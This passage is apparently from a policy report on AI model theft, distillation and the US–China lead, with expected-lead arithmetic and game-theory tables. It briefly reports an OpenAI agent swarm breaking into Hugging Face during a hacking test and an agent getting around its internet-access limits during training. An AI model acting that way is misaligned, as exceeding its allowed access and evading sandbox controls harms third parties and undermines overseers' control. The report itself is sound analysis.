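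The view that security will come too late has the most support. The SL5 Task Force forecasts this outcome if nothing changes, and that forecast fits both the low security levels that outsiders attributed to companies in 2025 and the modest promises in the companies' policies. Strong security may be possible and still come too late if companies keep postponing the expensive work, as competition encourages them to do. Even if the task force succeeds, a company will need up to six months to switch to SL5. To be ready on 1 January 2028, it would have to decide by July 2027, with the buildings, chips and vetted staff already in place.

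## How much of a lead survives a theft

If strong security is likely to come too late, racing makes sense only for a leader that can have a model stolen and still stay well ahead. Some people think the United States could. They say that a country short of chips can do little with a stolen model, that any model is out of date within months, and that using AI well matters more than having the best model.

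### The view that leaks do little harm

The argument about chips is the best developed. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), export controls have substantially slowed China, even though it still produces competitive models, because they affect a whole AI industry more than they affect a single training run. On this view, a thief avoids the training run, the part of the work that a chip shortage hampers least.

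The research organisation Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about companies in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such developers can copy the leaders' methods without a break-in, but Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap, partly because the leaders copy theirs too. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day its rival released it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing.

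Those three months are a useful lower bound for a thief who steals only algorithmic secrets. A thief who steals the weights doesn't have to wait, but the stolen model gradually becomes outdated. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index and finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a rival is seven months behind when it steals the leader's best model. The stolen model is then about eight points better than anything the rival has. Seven months later, the rival would have built an equally good model itself. The theft initially puts the rival seven months ahead of its own schedule, but that gain shrinks steadily to zero over the seven months unless the rival steals again or learns something from the model that speeds up its own work.

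Astral Codex Ten argues that advances in training methods made in the US or China soon spread to the other country or are stolen by it, so they have little effect on who is ahead, and compute decides whose models are better. It describes China's plan as accepting weaker models for some years but putting them to work faster, in factories, drones and missile targeting, while better American models answer questions in data centres.

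This argument is less reassuring than it seems, because if China is better at putting AI to work, a stolen American model would be worth more in Chinese hands than in American ones. Theft would then remove the one weakness in China's plan. Astral Codex Ten also supports protecting American secrets, and counts rules that force companies to secure their model weights as a help in the race.

### A stolen model that does research

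The case for indifference treats a model as a product that the thief runs until something better comes along. But a model that can do AI research can also help build its successor, so it need not be obsolete in seven months. Astral Codex Ten concedes much of this, saying that China's bet on robots and drones would look poor if American models reached superintelligence first.

The shortage of chips still slows such a thief down. A worked example in a LessWrong thread started by tlevin shows by how much, and why the leader might panic anyway. The leader has an AI agent that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a much better agent and another four to train one that is basically superintelligent. The rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, so each step takes it 20 months.

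Neither side knows these times exactly. The leader thinks each of its own steps will take two to eight months, and it knows even less about the rival, whose steps might take between five and 80 months. A careful leader plans for the short end of that range. A rival with the weights might finish in five months. Without them, it first has to build a comparable agent, which should take 18 months but might take only 12, so the leader can count on 12 + 5 = 17 months.

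At full speed, the leader needs eight months to finish. If it has 17 months, it can spend more than half its compute on safety work and still expect to be first, and it has time to negotiate with the rival over verification and sharing the benefits. If it has five months, it cannot be sure of winning even if it does no safety work. Each government in the example fears that the other's superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent, so neither is likely to take the chance.

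The arithmetic is wrong because five months is the low estimate for one step, and the rival has to take two. Counting both gives a margin of about ten months after a theft and 22 without one. That is less alarming, but ten months is still within the four to 16 months the leader may need to finish.

The example also shows how much the answer depends on the leader's attitude to risk. On the best guesses, the rival needs 58 months without the stolen weights and 40 with them, so theft cuts the leader's time by 31%, which would look like a setback to a leader who plans for the likely case. On the cautious figures as first given, theft cuts it by 71%, which would look like a disaster to a leader who plans for the bad case.

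All of this assumes that a fifth of the compute means a fifth of the speed. On that assumption, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute would take 64 months for each step. Another participant in the thread expects an AI of this kind to find methods that drastically cut the compute needed for training, which would let the rival do much more with a small stock of chips. The leader could use such methods too. Epoch AI thinks companies with more compute will gain more from AI-run research, because they can run more copies of the best models. It also thinks the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. If so, a leader whose automated researcher's weights were stolen might still pull away from the thief, though more slowly than without the theft. Nobody has data on this, since no laboratory has yet automated most of its research.

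### What espionage saved the Soviet Union

The best-documented theft of a decisive technology is the theft of the atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before the first American test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one.

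On that estimate, espionage saved the Soviet Union roughly two or three years. The American monopoly lasted four years when it might have lasted six or seven, so the theft removed a third of the lead or a little more. It removed no more than that even though the Soviets had excellent physicists, a working design and a dictator who gave the project whatever it needed.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find, mine and process uranium before it could make plutonium. In 1945 Soviet teams in occupied Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, later estimated that this had saved about a year. The seized uranium therefore saved perhaps a third to half as much time as the secrets did. Chips play a similar role in AI, and a rival that smuggles or rents them may gain as much as one that steals a model.

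The comparison fits algorithmic secrets better than weights. Fuchs passed on a description of how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to build reactors, factories and the bomb itself. A thief with a model's weights has the finished model and can run it the same week, so a theft of weights should remove more of the lead than Fuchs did, at least for a while. An AI that does research can also help design its successor, which an atomic bomb cannot do. Both differences suggest a third is a low estimate for the theft of such an AI, though it might be about right for the theft of methods.

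### How long the American lead is now

How many months of a lead a theft would erase depends on how long the lead is. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours gives a similar estimate of six and a half months, but for 2026 rather than as an average over several years.

Such estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and the gap jumps with each release. In July 2025 Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 at the end of March, so the lag was about four months. The models that DeepSeek and Moonshot released in November and December 2025 scored no higher than Alibaba's, so by the end of the year the lag had grown to nine months. An analyst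 would have concluded that China was catching up fast in July but falling behind in December.

The measured gap also depends on how the analyst matches models. Two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst must choose which American model to treat as equal to a Chinese one. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, picking the nearest model above or below the Chinese one makes the gap look too long or too short. The alternative is to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. At the end of 2025, Google's best model scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and the best Chinese models scored about 145. At 14 points a year, that difference is between seven and eight months, close to the average.

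Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found the previous October. It compares models regardless of country, so it doesn't measure China's position directly. The gap shrank in the first study and grew slightly in the second, but neither change is large enough to settle whether China is catching up.

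Percentage estimates are less useful here. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap in scores between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford's AI Index. A leader uses or loses months, and even a small gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

The lead in compute looks far larger than the lead in models. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect a 16-to-1 disadvantage in compute to leave China about 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Doubling compute again would cost the leader hundreds of billions of dollars and gain it about three months, and a theft could easily take away more than that.

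Other analysts count compute and convert it into lead time differently. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a lead of only three to six months from five times the compute. Its *Why America Wins* attributes the short lead to each country's chips being divided among many companies and uses. A country's total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its best laboratory has, which is what matters in a race between laboratories. A single Chinese project that pooled the country's chips could shrink the gap without stealing anything.

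### What distillation already takes

The lag of six and a half months is half of what compute alone would predict. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures are consistent, since four times the chips is two doublings, worth six and a half months.

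Rivals have tried hard to copy Anthropic's model Claude through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since said that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

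When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In this respect distillation is more useful to a rival than stealing weights, because a rival with customer access can switch to each new model as it is released, while stolen weights start to become outdated on the day of the theft.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies claim that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They call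 distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development.

China denies this. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, quoted by CNN, called the American claims a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that China's progress reflected its self-reliance and its strength in science and technology, and asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations.

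There is fairly good evidence that the campaigns took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, and OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. It is much less clear how much the rivals gained, and people with no stake in defending China doubt that the campaigns were central to their progress. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, said that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, whose published research American scientists recognise as innovative. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a machine-learning blogger, calls the outputs of frontier models a fantastic start for teaching a new model to reason, but argues that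 they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the three campaigns in Anthropic's report as very mixed.

A rough calculation supports that last judgement. Epoch AI writes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced little more than 1 billion tokens, too few to account for much. MiniMax and Moonshot could have gained a good deal. The exchange counts include only the traffic that Anthropic detected.

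Distillation also makes an imperfect copy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. When its developers distilled it into a model of nearly the same size, the copy scored 62.1%, and a copy about a twenty-fifth of the size scored 33.8%. Epoch AI adds that a good reasoning model usually also needs a lot of trial-and-error training, which takes compute. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it, though it calls the evidence patchy. A fourfold gain is within that range. So the estimate that distillation halves the gap is plausible, but it is closer to the top of what the evidence supports than to the middle, and "critical core" is a stronger claim than the public can check.

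The present lead is what remains after one kind of copying, distillation. Epoch AI points out that a company could make distillation hard by keeping its most powerful models to itself or selling them only to selected customers, though it would give up revenue that pays for the next model. Stealing the weights would then be the main way to copy those models.

### A simple model of the expected lead

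Some illustrative arithmetic puts these pieces together. The numbers in it are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Let L be the lead in months, p the probability that a rival steals the leader's best model, and f the share of the lead that a theft removes. With probability 1 − p the leader keeps all of L, and with probability p it keeps L(1 − f). The expected lead is therefore

(1 − p)L + pL(1 − f) = L(1 − pf).

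Security work lowers the probability of theft from p₀ to p₁ but delays the leader by c months. The expected lead afterwards is L(1 − p₁f) − c, which is larger than before if

(p₀ − p₁)fL > c.

Suppose the probability of theft is 0.8 without security (p₀) and 0.3 with it (p₁), a theft removes three quarters of the lead (f = 0.75), and security delays the leader by a month and a half (c = 1.5). That loss is close to the cautious figure in the thread, where the leader's margin falls from 17 months to five. The delay is close to Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, though it is doubtful that so short a delay could reduce the risk that much against a determined state.

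| | 12-month lead | 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead without the security work | 4.8 months | 1.6 months |
| Expected lead with it, before subtracting the delay | 9.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Expected lead with it, after subtracting the delay | 7.8 months | 1.6 months |

A leader that is 12 months ahead gains three months by slowing down for security. A leader that is four months ahead gains nothing, and one with a shorter lead would lose time. Slowing down therefore helps less in a close race, contrary to the intuition that security is more urgent there, because the delay is just as long but a theft would erase a smaller lead.

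In this model, theft also reduces what a leader gains from racing. Suppose a hard push would add six months to the lead if nobody stole anything. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.75, theft passes 60% of that gain to the rival on average, so the push adds 2.4 months to the expected lead and brings the rival's arrival at the same capability forward by 3.6 months. For the leader with 12 months, the month and a half spent on security added more to the expected lead than the whole push would. Security also makes a later push more effective, because at p = 0.3 the same six months add 4.65 months to the expected lead and bring the rival forward by 1.35.

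The result depends heavily on f, the share of the lead that a theft removes, and the evidence on f is the weakest. Under the same assumptions, security work is worth doing only if the lead is longer than 3/f months. That threshold is three months if a theft removes the whole lead, and nine months if it removes a third, as Soviet espionage did by Holloway's estimate. At the present American lead of about six and a half months, the work is worth doing if a theft would remove more than about 46% of the lead. Someone who thinks a stolen model is soon out of date can therefore reasonably decline to slow down for security, but someone who expects the stolen model to do research cannot, even if they agree about every other number.

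The model assumes that p is fixed for each level of security, but a longer lead makes theft more tempting, and a state that fails once can try again. The previous section discusses whether developers can lower p by anything like this much. The model also treats f as a share between 0 and 1, although a thief that used the stolen system better than its owner could end up ahead.

The leader with 12 months and poor security keeps 4.8 months on average, but that average combines an 80% chance of keeping three months with a 20% chance of keeping all 12. If some piece of safety work needs at least six months, the leader has a 20% chance of having enough time. Doing the security work raises that chance to 70%, because the leader then keeps ten and a half months unless a theft succeeds. For the leader with four months, the two choices have the same average lead but different risks. If it does the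 security work and a rival steals the model anyway, it ends up half a month behind.

The model assumes that the delay happens once. Strict security may slow research for as long as it lasts, and a 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months every year, so a leader that tightens security early is slowed for longer. The model also leaves out other thieves and the possibility that a rival might respond to better security by racing harder or by sabotage. The 3.6 months measure only time, not the danger of powerful systems existing sooner in more than one place.

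Finally, the model gives every month of lead the same value. That is unlikely to be right, because a leader could do things with a year's lead that it could not do with twelve separate one-month leads. How much a year's lead allows depends on what the leader wants it for.

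## What a lead is for and whether slowing down forfeits it

Countries and companies want a lead for military superiority, commercial advantage, bargaining power or time to make AI safe. Model theft sets back some of these goals much more than others, so two people who agree on how many months a thief would gain can still disagree about how much that matters.

### Four uses of a lead

Aschenbrenner expects a lead in superintelligence to bring military dominance even over rivals with nuclear weapons. In Situational Awareness, he imagines sensors that find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage them, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A thief who copied the AI model could start designing such weapons but would not yet have any. The leader would keep the arsenal it had already built but could no longer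 expect to pull further ahead, and a thief with more factories might eventually overtake it.

A lead in hacking is easier to lose because it consists almost entirely of software. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes what could happen if the best model could break into anything that a weaker model defends. China might erase the savings of millions of Americans, and the United States could neither hack back nor sensibly respond with nuclear weapons. But a country that had stolen the attacker's model could use it to find and fix its own weaknesses before an attack. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of only months might be decisive relies partly on this kind of hacking, so the fastest route to dominance is also the easiest to block by stealing a model.

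Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. If his doubts are justified, a military lead is worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and a rival would gain less by stealing it.

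A commercial lead suffers least from theft, since spies rarely take a company's customers. Most Chinese companies give their best models away, and according to 80,000 Hours the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Preventing copying can cost a company more than the copying does. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic's new measures against distillation, which the company justifies partly on grounds of national security, might cost it 5–7% of its revenue.

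Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for bargaining. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Noahpinion likewise says China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if America is comfortably ahead. But bargaining power depends on what the other side believes. A Chinese government that expects to steal the finished system has little reason to accept terms beforehand, even if its spies would fail. If they have already succeeded in secret, American negotiators would be relying on a lead they no longer have.

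### How many months a delay needs

Theft most directly damages a lead meant to give the leader time to slow down. Aschenbrenner expects that the United States may have to slow down during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. It might, for instance, delay for six months to get more assurance that the systems are safe. If its rival kept to its old pace, a leader two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after that delay, while a leader two months ahead would be four months behind.

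The table shows how much of a lead remains after a theft. In one case the theft removes a third of the lead, which is Holloway's estimate for Soviet espionage. In the other it removes three quarters, as in the earlier model of the expected lead.

| Lead before the theft | Left if the theft removes a third | Left if it removes three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 3 months |
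| 6.5 months | 4.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 months | 1.3 months | 0.5 months |

The American lead is now about six and a half months, which is just enough for a six-month delay but would not be enough after a theft. In the worse case, even Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would barely cover that delay.

State intruders often stay hidden for years, so a government deciding whether to delay could not rule out that its rival had already copied the model. If it planned cautiously, it would assume the shorter lead that a theft would leave. The possibility of theft can therefore reduce the time available for delay even if nothing has been stolen.

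A leader can also use its lead without stopping development, by moving computing power from building stronger models to safety research. At a little over three months of lead per doubling of compute, a laboratory that gave half its compute to safety would eventually lose about that much, and one that gave three quarters would lose six and a half months, the entire current lead.

Ordinary safety rules would shorten a lead far less than either. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety legislation might add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. It also estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

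The value of the extra months depends on what researchers could do with them. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying them to learn how to control stronger ones, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks the models are good enough to learn from, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

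### Whether leaders spend their leads

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is Aschenbrenner's reasoning applied to a company. Amodei says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom hold such a lead for long. A foreign laboratory that stole Anthropic's model would become another close competitor, which would give Anthropic another reason not to pause.

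Both Anthropic and OpenAI still held back work later that year. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

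In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's delay of its next model in November was unusual because no incident prompted it.

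Even that six-week delay is less than a quarter of the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind. The pauses are also poor evidence that a company needs a long lead before it will stop, since neither company had one over the other. In August both slowed at about the same time, which limited what either could lose to the other. Companies may be able to pause for weeks in a close race but need a real lead to pause for months, though nobody has yet tried pausing for that long.

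Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* gives a more mixed account, in which the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Amodei admits that a careful company speeds up the whole field by being ahead, so a company that builds a lead to spend on safety may leave everyone else with less time.

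Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. A letter titled Pacing the Frontier, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared in July, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Amodei made his own call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and their governments then to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

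Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. He calls keeping that lead as large as possible "a key part of pacing within democracies", and he supports security measures, chip controls and curbs on distillation for that purpose.

But if the American lead is six to 12 months, and a slowdown can't exceed the lead, democracies acting alone can't gain two extra years, and could gain one only by using up a full 12-month lead. Gaining two would require either a much longer lead or a slowdown in China as well.

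The AI Futures Project's fictional scenario AI 2027 illustrates how model theft can affect a decision to slow down. China steals the weights of the leading American company's model early in 2027 but never fully closes the gap. When a whistleblower later leaks a memo about a misaligned system, American officials must decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. The more the theft has shortened the lead, the riskier it is to slow down. The story has two endings, one in which the officials tighten supervision and one in which they race. Both are invented, so they are not evidence of what a real government would do.

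The real government refused. President Trump said that the country must not lose its lead and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Yet his administration has been willing to give up some of that lead for sales and for security, though not for a slowdown. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, though Beijing told its companies to hold off buying. By June the administration had restricted access to what a speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, called the most powerful model in the world.

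A longer lead might not change officials' minds. Qian argues that the worry about China is more psychological than technical. Tests consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington also count China's strengths in other areas, many of which matter little for the most advanced AI. She thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements and generalize from single examples. If she is right, the lead officials would need to feel comfortable grows as fast as their actual lead. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which also makes it hard for a government to announce in advance how far ahead is enough.

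### Whether China could keep going alone

The calculations so far assume that China would keep its pace if America slowed. 80,000 Hours disputes this because it thinks China keeps up only with American help. Part of that help is chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and by the end of 2027 American chips will supply about two thirds of the computing power China uses. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

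The rest of the help comes from distillation. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A company that distils the finished model gets much of the benefit without repeating the experiments. Some experts therefore compare China to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

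If America slowed down, China would gain less from distillation because there would be fewer new models to copy. But China would still get chips unless the American government stopped them, and there might even be more to rent, since American laboratories that slowed down would probably need fewer. The government could therefore use China's dependence on chips to slow China deliberately.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it could not follow American work. Besides using distillation, a company that follows a few months behind can buy the same specialised training data far more cheaply, use methods that others have already proved, hear about new ideas from their inventors, or steal them.

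How much room this leaves to slow down depends on whether China can build on what it has copied once American progress stops. Suppose China is 6.5 months behind, would be 13 months behind without copying, and does its own research as fast as America normally does. If it can build on what it has copied, it would need 6.5 months to pass America. If copying only brings its models closer to American ones while its own research remains 13 months behind, it might draw level sooner but would need 13 months to pass.

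| American pace | China passes after, if it can build on what it copied | China passes after, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 26 months | 52 months |

Slowing down instead of stopping postpones the date when the lead runs out, but doesn't add to the total delay. At half speed for 13 months, American companies end up 6.5 months behind where they would have been, the same as if they had stopped for 6.5 months. The most delay America can gain by itself is therefore between 6.5 and 13 months, and at the end it has no lead left. On the assumption most favourable to the dependence argument, this just reaches the lower end of Amodei's year or two.

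ChinaTalk thinks limits on compute or on automated AI research would erase a substantial part of America's lead, but probably not all of it. It is more optimistic about requiring companies to test new models longer before release. If American laboratories hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories have to wait about six months longer to copy it, and the gap stays roughly the same.

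But delaying a model's release does not slow private development at the laboratories, so safety researchers get more time to test the finished model, but the next one arrives just as soon. The delay also makes theft more attractive, because a spy who copies the weights on the first day has the model six months before any customer, and before any rival that relies on distillation.

Other writers think America could slow down alone. mtslive's *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slower pace to threaten the West's position. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says.

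Some evidence points the other way. Chinese laboratories do innovate, though AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that they use most of their innovations to build products like the American ones. ByteDance may test how well they can do without copying, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever let the company overtake its rivals. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, so the ban is not clear proof that ByteDance thinks it can succeed without copying.

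China's dependence on foreign chips could also fade. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. In an interview with AI Proem, Paul Triolo says export controls have pushed China into a broad effort covering chips, tools, memory and software. But Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips, which suggests that self-reliance is years away. The prospect of self-reliance therefore matters less to a slowdown of months than to one of several years.

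The strongest objection concerns automated AI research. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese companies seem to have copied most, and come closest to the frontier, in models that write software on their own. Most AI research is software work, so a follower that copied this ability well could use it to improve its models without waiting for America. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher would get it there faster. The thief could then build on the copied work, as in the first column of the table, though it would still have fewer chips. The dependence argument is therefore much safer for a slowdown that begins before such systems exist, or while their weights are secure, than for one that begins afterwards.

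American measures against copying are a partial test of whether China depends on American help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. The American government has also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because of reduced access to chips, and that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. Both would be expected if China depends on American help. But the nine months are a forecast, the defences and the rental rules came at about the same time, and new American models also widened the gap, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed.

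Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret cutting off their rivals, and some Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on distillation is wise. If China learned to do without American models, it would no longer slow down when America did. But by the arithmetic above, it would also be 13 months behind instead of 6.5, and would need 13 months to pass America if America stopped. Ending the copying would double the time America has to slow down if China can build on what it copies, and leave that time unchanged if China cannot. The extra months would accumulate gradually, because China would keep what it had already copied and fall further behind only as American models improved. To use them, America would have to stop theft and distillation well before it slowed down.

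## Whether agreements or deterrence avoid the problem

If America slowed down alone, it could gain about a year at most, and it would have no lead left at the end. It could gain more time if China slowed down too, either because the two governments had agreed to or because each feared that the other would sabotage its project if it went too far. Aschenbrenner expects any such agreement to collapse, which is one of his main reasons for calling a hardened race the only sane option. A fair comparison of an agreement with a race has to assume that spies can steal models in both cases.

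### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Advocates of racing describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it better fits a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and reach a trust dilemma by changing one payoff at a time. The table gives one country's payoff in each outcome, and the other country's payoffs mirror them. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before that country should hold back too.

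| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Also the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Also doubts about dominance, including theft | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Also the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
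| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

The 11% comes from the earlier calculation with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. The same method gives 33% when the gains from cooperation are included, because 5p exceeds 3p + (1 − p) when p, the chance that the rival holds back, is above one third. The percentages are illustrative, since only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

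A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both countries race. The trust dilemma has two, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because of theft. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but a country certain that its rival will hold back gets 3 either way, and a country with any doubt should still race. Holding back becomes clearly better only when they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the danger of war. An advocate of racing who doubts that cooperation would work has no reason to accept that increase.

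The table also leaves out the chance that a country that held back steals the system from one that raced. Suppose a successful theft splits the winner's gain, so that each country gets 1.5 instead of one getting 3 and the other nothing. If thefts succeed 80% of the time, the lone racer expects 1.8 and the country that held back expects 1.2. Holding back then gives 5 rather than 1.8 if the rival holds back, and 1.2 rather than 1 if the rival races. It is better in both cases, so the countries would not need to trust each other. But this holds only if each country can steal from the other equally easily, and it ignores the danger of two countries having the system instead of one.

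Some governments might race even if they took human extinction seriously. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that thinks this way will build superintelligence. For America to hold back in this example, an agreement would have to lower the chance of China building it to below 10%, such as through inspections.

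### A moratorium in each country's own interest

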